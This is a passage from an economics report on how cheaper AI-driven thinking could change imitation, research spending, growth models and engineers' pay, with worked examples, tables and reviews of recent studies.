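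Investors now seem to trust software profits less, but nobody has measured how much of this is due to cheaper imitation. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told reporters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres make AI coding more widely available.

### When companies lose and society gains

Companies have never captured all the benefits of their research. In a study of 17 industrial innovations, Mansfield and colleagues found a median private return of 25% a year and a median social return of 56%. A follow-up study of 20 innovations found a private return of 36% and a social return of 70%, and another, also of 20, found 24% and 99%. Mansfield warns that each of these studies has serious limitations, but all three found a much higher social return than private return.

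Cheaper imitation can widen this gap. Suppose a device costs $50 to make, and its inventor sells a million a year at $100 each, for a profit of $50 million. If demand falls in a straight line to zero at a price of $150, buyers gain another $25 million, since many would have paid more. Rivals then copy the device, the price drops to $60 and sales rise to 1.8 million. The inventor keeps half the market and earns $9 million a year, the rivals together earn the same, and buyers gain $81 million. Not counting the rivals' one-off costs of imitation, the total benefit rises from $75 million to $99 million a year.

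This benefit exists only if somebody develops the device. At an interest rate of 5%, $9 million a year for ever is worth $180 million. If development costs $200 million, a company that expects imitators from the start won't pay for it, and society loses the $99 million a year. If cheap thinking cuts the development cost to $67 million, the company can go ahead despite the imitators. In *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) make the same point about policy, arguing that inventors need less protection when creation gets cheaper and more when copying gets easier.

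Online piracy sharply reduced the music industry's revenue, but over the same period digital tools made it far cheaper to record and distribute an album, which had traditionally cost about $1 million to bring to market. The number of new songs rose sharply. The example is a better guide to software than to medicine, because new drugs need clinical trials.

Cuntz and colleagues point out that patents would be unnecessary if AI did all the inventing and nothing else cost money. But in drug development, most of the spending comes after the invention, and companies need some way to earn it back. Governments could protect the test data instead of the idea, by barring competitors for some years from using a company's trial results to get their own version approved. This works even for molecules that can't be patented.

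Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger and longer protection could encourage more ambitious research. In their model, companies aim too low from society's point of view whenever each innovation adds less than about 172% to existing knowledge, which nearly any real innovation would. They hold the number of researchers and the automation share fixed, and their model contains no patent system. Stronger patents could also block the follow-up work that makes ambitious research valuable to others.

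Public funding avoids this problem because a government doesn't need to sell the results. The case for it is strongest where experiments are expensive, the results are easy to copy and many people benefit, as in a trial of an old, unpatented drug against a new disease. If every manufacturer can use the result, cheap imitation helps spread the benefit. The case is weaker for desk research that AI has made cheap enough that companies would do it anyway.

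## What happens to total research spending

When desk research costs almost nothing, a given amount of it takes little money, but people may want far more of it. A fall in the price of research can therefore raise or lower the total that companies and governments spend, depending on the *price elasticity of demand*. This is the percentage by which funders increase the amount of research they buy when its price falls by 1%.

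### A tenfold fall in price

If this elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, the amount of research that funders buy is proportional to *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the price of a given result. Spending is price times amount, so it is proportional to

*p* × *p*^(−*e*) = *p*^(1 − *e*).

The table shows what happens if the price falls to a tenth.

| Price elasticity of demand | Amount of research | Total spending |
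|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to 10% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | Falls to 32% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | Rises 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 100 times as much | Rises 10-fold |

Spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) states this condition for computing. Such a rise is often called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, where spending falls by two thirds, funders get more than three times as much research.

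### What makes demand for research elastic

Demand for research is elastic if many projects are only slightly too expensive today. Suppose a drug company can justify one project at $100 million. If the price halves and two more projects become profitable, the company spends $150 million on all three. If no others become profitable, it spends $50 million. Rare diseases are a likely source of extra projects, because a drug for a few thousand patients may never earn back today's development costs. But a washing machine maker that needs one new motor every five years won't order more designs because each one is cheaper, so its spending on them falls.

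Demand for research is less elastic if each further result is worth much less than the last, as a tenth painkiller usually is, or if funders can't use more results, for example because they have no factory to make the product. If results are easy to copy, companies will spend less on research at any given price. A research council with a fixed budget has a demand elasticity of exactly 1, since it spends the same amount whatever research costs.

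Funders who expect cognitive labour to get cheaper may postpone projects, so spending could fall for a few years and then rise.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the price elasticity of demand for AI itself, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, two services that sell access to AI models. They found a short-run elasticity just above 1, which they think leaves little room for a Jevons effect. At an elasticity of 1.1, even a thousandfold fall in price would only double spending.

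Demand may respond more over longer periods. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that when AI gets cheaper, users also switch to more complex systems of agents that need more computing for each task. This is plausible for research, since a laboratory that once asked an AI for a summary may now ask it to plan a whole project. But both papers are about demand for AI in general, and a company can buy much more AI without doing more research.

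### How companies respond to tax credits

Tax credits provide more direct evidence, because they lower the price of research. If a government refunds 20 cents of every dollar a company spends on R&D, the company pays 80 cents for a dollar's worth of research. Rao and Simcoe's *Tax Incentives for Research & Development* lists estimates of the elasticity ranging from 0.4 in a study of French companies to 4.6 in a study of small Canadian ones. Two earlier reviews put the elasticity at about 1.

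Much of this variation comes from company size. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) combined survey and tax data from 19 OECD countries for 2000 to 2021 and found an overall elasticity of about 0.5. The elasticity was above 1.5 for small and medium-sized companies that do relatively little R&D, and close to zero for large companies that do a lot.

Appelt and colleagues partly attribute the difference to credit. Small companies often can't borrow enough for the research they want to do, so a tax refund lets them go ahead. Companies that do little research can also buy new technology built into equipment, and may switch to developing their own when research gets cheaper. Large companies take longer to adjust, but even in the long run their response is much weaker.

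Large companies, those with at least 250 employees, accounted for 88% of business R&D spending in the United States in 2020. If companies responded to cheap AI as they typically do to tax credits, total R&D spending would fall.

However, the response to such a small change in price is a poor guide to the response to a very large one. In an extreme case, companies with 88% of spending would buy no more research as its price fell, and the rest would have an elasticity of 1.5. A tenfold fall in price would then cut total spending to 47% of today's level, but a hundredfold fall would raise it to 121%, nearly all of it from companies that now spend little. Large companies might also respond to a tenfold fall even if they ignore a tax credit, because such a fall could make new kinds of research profitable.

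Spending can also rise without producing more research. Rao and Simcoe cite the economist Austan Goolsbee, who argued in 1998 that subsidies may mostly raise the pay of scientists and engineers if they are scarce. AI could ease that shortage, but extra demand could raise the price of laboratories and chips instead.

### From salaries to computing and tests

If thinking gets cheaper and experiments don't, a larger share of the money will go to experiments. The next table uses the $100 million budget again, assuming that all labour is thinking and that it becomes 100 times cheaper. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, a result then costs 16% of what it does today.

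| Price elasticity of demand for research | Total spending, $ million | Thinking | Experiments and other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 7 | 33 |
| 1 | 100 | 17 | 83 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 42 | 208 |

Spending on experiments holds steady even when the total drops by 60%, and rises sixfold in the last row. Spending on thinking, whether people or AI do it, grows only if the price elasticity is above about 1.8. A research budget can therefore more than double while spending on thinking falls.

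Laboratories could not expand sixfold quickly because builders and equipment makers would be short of capacity, so some of the extra money would go on higher prices. A company's accounts would also change if an AI did exactly the same work as an engineer, because the company would pay for computing instead of a salary.

In an older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) measured how much computing AI-assisted research needs. They analysed 151 deep-learning models, published between 2012 and 2021, that classify images or find objects in them. They compared each model's accuracy with that of earlier ones, and estimated how much of the improvement was associated with more computing and how much with more capable researchers. To measure the researchers' ability, they trained a neural network to predict a paper's success from its authors' track records.

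With both tasks combined, 1% more computing went with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human ability went with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. A company that wants the most progress for its money should split its budget in the same proportions, with about a third going to computing. Computing's share ranged from 29% to 44% across all versions of the analysis. Equipment takes between 3% and 20% of research spending in most fields of science and engineering at American universities. Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that deep-learning research is about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research overall.

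"Economic Impacts of AI-Augmented R&D" estimated an elasticity of substitution close to 1 between computing and researchers, so cheaper chips alone would leave computing's share of a research budget roughly unchanged. Computing's share of total research spending would grow as more fields adopt deep learning. In the paper's growth model, if all US research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average since 1948, because a country can add computers faster than scientists.

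The study's data end before ChatGPT's release, and people did the thinking behind all these models. Computer vision also had plenty of free labelled images and a clear measure of success, advantages that most research lacks. A biologist who adopts deep learning may have to spend the extra money on measurements before more computing helps. The study is therefore better evidence that AI shifts budgets away from salaries than of how large the shift will be in other fields.

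Technology companies have already moved in this direction. According to Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026), large US technology companies cut about 20,000 jobs within a year while their buildings, machines and other physical assets grew by more than $215 billion. However, these assets include data centres, many of which serve customers, so only part of the shift concerns research.

### Where research spending is growing

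The OECD tracks 60 of the world's largest research spenders through their company reports. These companies account for about 46% of the R&D of the top 2,000 corporate investors, according to OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026). The panel's spending grew much faster in the first half of 2026 than in 2025, according to OECD figures released in November 2026 and reported by IT-Online and Infobae's *OCDE* (2026). The table shows inflation-adjusted growth from a year earlier.

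| Sector | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer services | About 15% | 23% |
| Computer hardware and electronics | About 7% | 20% |
| Life sciences | About 0% | 2% |
| Automotive and aerospace | Decline | Decline |
| All 60 companies | 5.6% | 13.9% |

Software and hardware companies made up over 60% of the panel's R&D in 2025 and accounted for about 13 of the 13.9 percentage points of growth. R&D spending by the rest of the panel hardly grew. Nvidia, Meta and Samsung Electronics increased their spending most. The OECD links the growth in digital research to the development and use of frontier AI models.

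The panel overstates growth in total research because digital companies make up a larger share of it than of the economy. In 2024, the latest year with official figures, total R&D grew by 3.4% in the United States and 0.4% in the European Union, according to the OECD (2026). FRED's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) puts private R&D investment in the United States at $844 billion in 2025, up 6% from 2024 before adjusting for inflation. The panel also leaves out smaller AI companies, and it missed the first wave of AI research because start-ups did most of it.

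American data also show that the growth is concentrated. For the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026), Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li counted the positive and negative words in what companies told investors about AI each quarter. Companies that spoke often and favourably about AI accounted for all the growth in R&D spending by listed US companies from early 2024. They added 8 percentage points to growth in 2025, 7 of them from the very largest companies in the group.

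Favourable talk about AI doesn't prove that AI caused the spending, because a company with a growing AI budget has an incentive to praise AI to its investors. Still, the companies praising AI include Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, which build AI or the equipment for it. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) also finds that AI-related R&D is growing rapidly, though software and biotechnology dominate corporate research.

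Adjusted for inflation, government research budgets in OECD countries fell by 3.7% in 2024 and 2.7% in 2025, which took them below their 2020 level. In 2025 they fell by 7.8% in the United States, 3.7% in Japan and 0.9% in Germany. These figures exclude tax relief for companies' research, which grew from 6% of government support for R&D in 2000 to 18% in 2024.

### Whether cheaper thinking explains the growth

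Most of the growth in research spending comes from companies that are building AI, so it can't show how demand for research responds to cheaper thinking. Their research helps make thinking cheaper, and they would have spent more even if the price had stayed the same, because they expect large profits from AI and fear falling behind their rivals.

AI companies know most about what AI will soon be able to do, and they have increased their research spending faster than anyone else. This counts against the prediction that companies will hold back on research now because they expect AI to do it soon for almost nothing. AI companies may be wrong, or competition may force them to spend more than they would like, but they clearly place a high value on getting results early.

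Drug companies and carmakers are a better test of demand, because they use AI in their research but don't depend on selling it. Their spending shows no sign of a boom so far. *AI driving up innovation investment, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Sacha Wunsch-Vincent of the World Intellectual Property Organization as saying that traditional big spenders on research, such as the pharmaceutical, car and construction industries, are cutting back. Automotive and aerospace research spending began to fall in late 2024, according to OECD data, so cheap AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

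Kalyani and Li found that smaller companies enthusiastic about AI added only about one percentage point to R&D growth in 2025, although many of them told investors they use it to innovate and develop products. This may partly reflect their size, because a small company can double its research with little effect on the national total.

Plans for 2026 were somewhat more positive. NAM (2026), the US manufacturers' association, reported a yearly survey of industrial research managers in which 48% expected to spend more and 19% less. Those with growing budgets planned to focus mainly on AI, data management and new business. Some of that money will pay for adopting AI, and adoption can raise research budgets for a few years even if AI later makes research cheaper.

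Research can also grow a lot while spending stays flat. The OECD adjusts its figures for general inflation, which is a poor measure of changes in the price of a research result. If AI made drug research 10% cheaper, a 2% rise in spending would pay for 13% more of it. Whether that has happened depends on whether companies now get more drug candidates, trials and approvals for their money.

Governments are cutting research budgets for reasons that have little to do with AI. The OECD describes them reducing payments to research institutions and merging overlapping programmes to save money. The cuts add up to about 6% over two years, so the amount of research could stay the same if its price also fell by about 6%. A mathematics department might already save that much with AI, but an observatory that spends most of its budget on running a telescope probably can't.

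## How much faster research adds to economic growth

If AI lets laboratories do far more research for the same money, incomes should eventually rise faster, but economists disagree widely about how much faster. In one model, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, while in another it accelerates without limit within six years.

### The equation for new ideas

Growth models usually reduce technology to one number, *A*, which measures how much people can produce with given amounts of labour and equipment. In the standard equation, technology grows at the yearly rate

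*g* = *cR*^*λ*/*A*^*β*,

where *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant.

The exponent *λ* measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work, with lower values meaning more duplication. At *λ* = 1, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow twice as fast. At *λ* = 0.5, it makes technology grow only 41% faster.

The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At *β* = 0, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same rate for ever. At *β* = 3, once technology has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep up the same growth rate. (It is the parameter *φ* from the formulas for research progress, written as *β* = 1 − *φ*.)

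Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster than before. If *λ* is 1, they estimate that *β* is about 3.

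At that value, research effort has to grow by 3% a year for technology to grow by 1% a year. The past century's steady growth therefore depended on hiring ever more researchers, which a country can't do indefinitely if all its researchers are human.

### What a hundredfold rise in research would do

Suppose technology grows by 1% a year and research effort by 3%, until AI makes research effort 100 times as large overnight. Research effort then keeps growing by 3% a year. With *λ* at 1 and *β* at 3, the equation gives these results.

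| Time after the jump | Yearly growth of technology | Technology compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 100% | Same |
| 1 year | 25% | 1.6 times |
| 5 years | 7% | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | 3.8% | 3.0 times |
| 20 years | 2.2% | 3.6 times |
| 50 years | 1.3% | 4.3 times |
| In the long run | 1% | 4.6 times |

Growth surges at first, then falls back to its old rate because researchers quickly use up the ideas within their reach. After ten years, technology is about 110 years ahead of where it would have been.

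If researchers duplicate each other's work, the gain comes more slowly. Values of 0.5 for *λ* and 1.5 for *β* fit the same history of steady growth. With these values, the jump raises growth to only 10% at first, and after ten years technology is 1.7 times as advanced rather than three times. The long-run gain is 4.6 times in both cases because it depends only on the ratio of the two exponents.

### When automation raises growth for good

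For growth to stay higher, research effort has to keep growing faster than before. Aghion and colleagues worked out when automation achieves this. If AI takes over some research tasks and then no more, it raises the level of technology but leaves long-run growth unchanged, much as in the table. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. For example, a thousand researchers spread over 100 tasks provide 10 people for each task, but once machines do 90 of the tasks, there are 100 people for each of the remaining 10. Long-run growth then rises even if the number of researchers stays the same, as long as laboratories also have plenty of machines.

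If machines do everything, a country can build more researchers in factories. Growth could then accelerate until the model's equations give infinite income at a definite date, which economists call a *singularity*. Income can't actually become infinite, so the result means that growth becomes extremely fast until something outside the model stops it.

Even complete automation of research doesn't guarantee a singularity. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, which makes bottlenecks weaker than most estimates suggest, and output is proportional to *A*, the condition is

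*b*/(*β*(1 − *α*)) > 1,

where machines do a fraction *b* of research and a fraction *α* of the work of producing goods. With *β* at 3 and fully automated research, machines would also have to do more than two thirds of the work of producing goods. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing: AI may be a better fisherman, but it doesn't add fish to the pond.

Trammell and Korinek reached a similar conclusion in their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). Fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

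### Why weak links could slow everything down

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) base a forecast on the history of automation. The paper assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between the economy's tasks, so slow tasks hold back the whole economy.

Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy. Output then rises by a factor of

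(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)),

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2% richer at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work, and that work made up a third of the economy, output would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50% at 0.5 and 3.4-fold at 0.75.

These are one-off gains. According to Jones and Tonetti, most past growth came from handing more and more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do. They estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had automated no more tasks, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

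Their growth model includes a feedback loop in which automation leads to more ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across all American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

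That last result requires machines to take over every task eventually. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, infinitely good machines for the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth would later slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year in the model. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects the large gains to arrive late because machines must first take over the vast majority of weak links.

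The forecast depends on how fast automation proceeds, and the evidence on this is limited. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far companies had automated them in different years, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate for American business, machines improved at a typical task at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

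The past may also be a poor guide to AI. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation could come much earlier than in the paper's fastest scenario. That scenario now has growth of 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30%. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the wider disagreement to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint and most people in AI companies don't.

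### Feedback loops that could outrun the bottlenecks

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, arrive at much faster growth by connecting several kinds of research. Better software helps chip designers, for example, and better chips let AI companies run more software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

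In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of other research leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the second loop, more capable AI raises output, and some of that output pays for computing power to train AI, run it and do experiments. Economic growth also generates more data to train on. The same reasoning can apply to a single AI company, with revenue in place of national output, so the loop could start long before AI has changed the wider economy.

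The papers by Davidson and colleagues and by Jones and Tonetti both allow for an eventual explosion in growth, but differ mainly on how quickly it comes. Jones and Tonetti assume that machines will take over the last tasks at a pace based on past automation. Davidson and colleagues start from recent AI progress, which has been far faster. Their result under bottlenecks holds only if automation in other fields keeps up.

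Recent evidence supports part of each position. By Anthropic's estimates, Claude's share of the company's AI research grew much faster in 2026 than automation did in any industry that Jones and Tonetti studied. But this research is done on computers, and nothing comparable has happened in building laboratories or running clinical trials.

In Tadepalli's model, more efficient AI has the same effect as population growth in older growth models, because it increases the number of researchers. But growth still slows if some tasks in AI research remain that only people can do.

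### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. The main reason is that AI research effort has been growing roughly 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by a few per cent. Once AI does as much research as people do, total effort could increase many times over within a few years.

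In the standard equation, with *λ* at 1 and *β* at 3, a century of progress at 1% a year takes as much research as 640 years at today's level, because effort has to keep growing to sustain that rate. Doing it in ten years requires 64 times today's research effort, or about 540 times if *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1.5. If AI research effort started level with that of human researchers and grew 25-fold a year, it would pass 64 times today's level in under a year and a half and reach 540 times in about two years. So if research needed only thinking, a century of progress in a decade would be quite plausible, even though ideas are getting harder to find.

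The calculation depends mainly on experiments. If they make up a third of research and their elasticity of substitution with thinking is 0.5, unlimited thinking would only triple effective research effort unless the number of experiments also grew. To reach 64 times today's effort, the world would need at least 21 times as many experiments.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that better technology will lead to better robots, which could build factories that make more robots. In the past, extra machines were of limited use without people to run them. If robots did that work, industry could keep growing faster until natural resources ran short. This expansion could supply the missing experiments, but it would take time. Even if robots doubled the number of laboratories in the world every two years, a 21-fold increase would take nearly nine years, which is most of the decade.

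The pace also affects what today's research is worth. With 64 times as much research effort, the world could repeat a year of today's research in about six days. Projects that pay off only after research reaches that speed would be worth little, though any earlier benefits would be unaffected. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, today's research would keep its value nearly as long as it does now.

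### How much of past growth came from research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will contribute more to the economy by automating ordinary work than by speeding up research.

Erdil and Barnett start with American labour productivity, or output per hour, which grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About 0.8 percentage points of that came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from more labour or capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points to research by private companies. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, using an estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) that it accounts for a quarter of the growth in total factor productivity. The total is 0.4 points, or about 20% of labour productivity growth.

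About half of the growth came from giving each worker more machines, buildings and other capital. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge accounted for much of the rest. Erdil and Barnett check this against US spending, which is about $5 trillion a year on capital and $1 trillion on private research, roughly the same ratio as their contributions to growth. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more ordinary work to automate.

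They concede that these figures may understate research's contribution, because others copy its results and because researchers duplicate each other's work. They calculate that 1% more research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, even if research were the only source of productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume. Adding 1% more capital would raise output by about the same amount, and 1% more labour would raise it by twice as much.

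Another problem is that growth accounting separates research from investment, although new technology often makes investment worthwhile. A company buys a new machine because it can do something the old one couldn't. If capital earns 40% of national income, each percentage point of productivity growth eventually leads to enough extra investment to raise output per worker by 1.67 points. Research would then account for about 35% of labour productivity growth instead of 20%.

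Erdil and Barnett also think AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They went through 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials.

Critics reply that AI research could be an exception. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive to run. Unlike surgery, their work faces little regulation, and one good idea can make up for many failed attempts. AI companies also understand this work better than any other and have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Anthropic's figures and the recent wave of mathematical proofs support this reply for research that needs few physical tasks, but they provide little evidence about medical scientists.

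Others object to measuring the value of AI by output alone. A cure for a common cancer could be worth far more to people than it adds to national income. Governments may also value faster research in chips or weapons more than an equal gain in output, because it gives them power over rivals.

The share of past growth that came from research isn't enough to predict AI's effect, because AI may change research much more than other work. But Erdil and Barnett's argument weakens the case for expecting faster research alone to transform incomes. Companies also have to build, sell and install what researchers invent, and AI that helps with this work could raise output even if research didn't speed up.

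### The second bottleneck

Progress in one field raises national income only as far as the rest of the economy can use it. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks limit progress within each field and slow industries limit how much that progress adds to the whole economy.

Suppose an economy has two equally large parts, each with productivity growth of 1% a year. AI then raises this to 10% in the part that makes things like software and electronics, while the part that includes housing, care and restaurants stays at 1%. Growth in the whole economy jumps to 5.5%, but spending then shifts towards the slow part, as Baumol observed. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, growth falls to 3.6% after 20 years and 1.9% after 50.

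Industries can improve at very different rates. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the fastest computers became about 100 billion times as fast between 1943 and 2016. Power stations improved only modestly over the same period, partly because the laws of physics limit how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into electricity. Overall economic growth didn't accelerate despite the gains in computing.

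Jones thinks health works the same way, because a person can die when any one of many organs fails. A cure for heart disease would save many lives, but the survivors could still get cancer or dementia. Researchers would have to make progress against most of these diseases to extend life greatly.

Growth ten times as fast as today's requires AI to speed up research in most fields. A much smaller acceleration would still make people much richer over time. In Jones's example, productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and after 150 years people are about 50 times as rich as today, rather than about 15 times.

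### More papers without more progress

Growth models assume that more research effort always produces at least some extra progress. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, question this in *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025). They point out that the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but by many measures scientific progress has not. AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to write without removing whatever slows progress down. They compare this to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam.

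One of their concerns is that scientists get jobs and grants for publishing, so they may use AI to produce more papers instead of better ones. Another is that AI can make good predictions without helping anyone understand why they are right. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth could predict the planets' positions quite well by adding more circles to their model. AI might have improved their predictions and given them less reason to look for the right explanation.

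EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises a similar doubt about the economy. The world has added many researchers over recent decades without the faster growth that simple models predict, and good ideas still face barriers before anyone uses them. A new power line design, for example, can't lower electricity prices until someone gets permission to build it.

The evidence from papers fits two explanations. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues argue, the extra researchers were needed just to keep progress going, and AI could help by supplying many more. If scientists are mainly producing papers that nobody needs, more AI researchers working under the same incentives would add little. Both are probably true to some extent, and counting papers can't show how much each matters. Measures such as crop yields or patient survival are better, because a field can't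 raise them just by publishing more.

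## What human engineering expertise would be worth

Faster growth raises average incomes, but an engineer's pay could rise or fall. Work can be very useful and badly paid, because a client won't pay more for it than the cheapest alternative would cost. Suppose a bridge is worth $50 million to a town, no matter who designs it. If only one person could design it, she could charge millions. If a thousand people can, the town hires one of them for about $120 an hour. If an AI can do the work too, the rate drops to the cost of the AI's computing.

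Pay therefore depends on how scarce a skill is, and AI's effect on that scarcity depends on how much of the job it can do. For example, an engineer who designs small road bridges might spend 1,000 hours on each one: 200 deciding what to build, 400 on drawings, calculations and simulations, 200 on soil and load tests, and 200 checking everything and signing it off. At $120 an hour, she would charge $120,000 for a bridge that costs $1.2 million in all.

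### When AI takes over part of the job

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson observe that a job combines hard and easy tasks, which the same person usually has to do. In their model, people can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, so only those who can do the hardest task qualify for the job. If machines take over the easy tasks, the people who qualify spend more time on what only they can do. Their pay rises, but fewer workers are expert enough for the tasks that remain. If machines take over the hard tasks, less expert people can do the rest, so more of them enter the job and pay falls.

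Two kinds of American clerk show how the effect of automation depends on which tasks it takes over. Computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping of accounting clerks, leaving them with problems that required training. Between 1980 and 2018 their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Computers also took over the most expert tasks of stock and inventory clerks, leaving them with counting, weighing and shelving. Over the same period their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

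To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that had disappeared or appeared. They measured how expert each task is from its description, counting rare words used mainly in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology, as signs of expertise. The measure predicts pay well. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 36% more.

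| Change in an occupation's tasks | Associated change in pay | Associated change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| Required expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5% |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

The second row matters for engineers because new tools often create new tasks. If simulation lets engineers test a bridge against floods that nobody used to consider, and someone has to interpret the results, engineers' pay and employment could both rise.

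To test whether automation caused these changes, Autor and Thompson used each occupation's routine tasks in 1977 to predict which tasks it would lose. The results for pay hold up. The effect on employment is statistically significant only if they exclude four occupations in which employment collapsed, including telephone operators and lathe operators. Their model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, but these four kept very few. If AI learned to do nearly everything an engineer does, what happened to telephone operators would be a better guide to engineers' prospects than what happened to accounting clerks.

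Suppose that AI takes over the bridge engineer's drawings, calculations and simulations, which a recent graduate could do. A bridge now takes her 600 hours, so at the old fee she would earn $200 an hour. But other engineers save the same time and can undercut her. If competition brings her rate back to $120, the fee falls to $72,000 and the whole bridge becomes 4% cheaper. Few towns will build another bridge for a 4% discount, so the country needs almost 40% fewer hours of bridge engineering, at the same hourly rate as before.

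That is a worse outcome for engineers than Autor and Thompson's model predicts, because they assume demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price. They acknowledge that weak demand could also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. Demand is more likely to respond where engineers' pay makes up most of the product's cost, as in software.

If AI instead decided what to build and checked the result, a technician who earns $50 an hour could do the remaining soil and load tests. More people could do the job, so its pay would fall towards $50 an hour. This could happen even while AI still did easier tasks badly, since the tasks people find easy aren't necessarily the first that AI takes over. In mathematics, it took over the proofs, which had required the most expertise.

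### When AI can answer most questions

*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models AI that can create new knowledge almost as well as the best people. It places questions on a line from 0 to 1, with a single known answer in the middle. A question's distance from that answer, *d*, measures how unfamiliar it is. For the bridge engineer, a standard concrete bridge on firm ground has a small *d*, and a bridge made of a new material in an earthquake zone has a large one.

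Routine workers apply existing knowledge. Their answer to a question is worth

1 − *d*/*q*,

and nothing once the distance exceeds *q*. Experts, whom the paper calls geniuses, work out the answer afresh. Their answer is worth

1 − *ηd*²,

where *η* measures how quickly the work gets harder with distance. AI follows the same formula with a higher *η*, so it falls further behind human experts as questions become less familiar. The table shows an example with *q* at 0.25 and *η* at 1 for human experts and 3 for AI.

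| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

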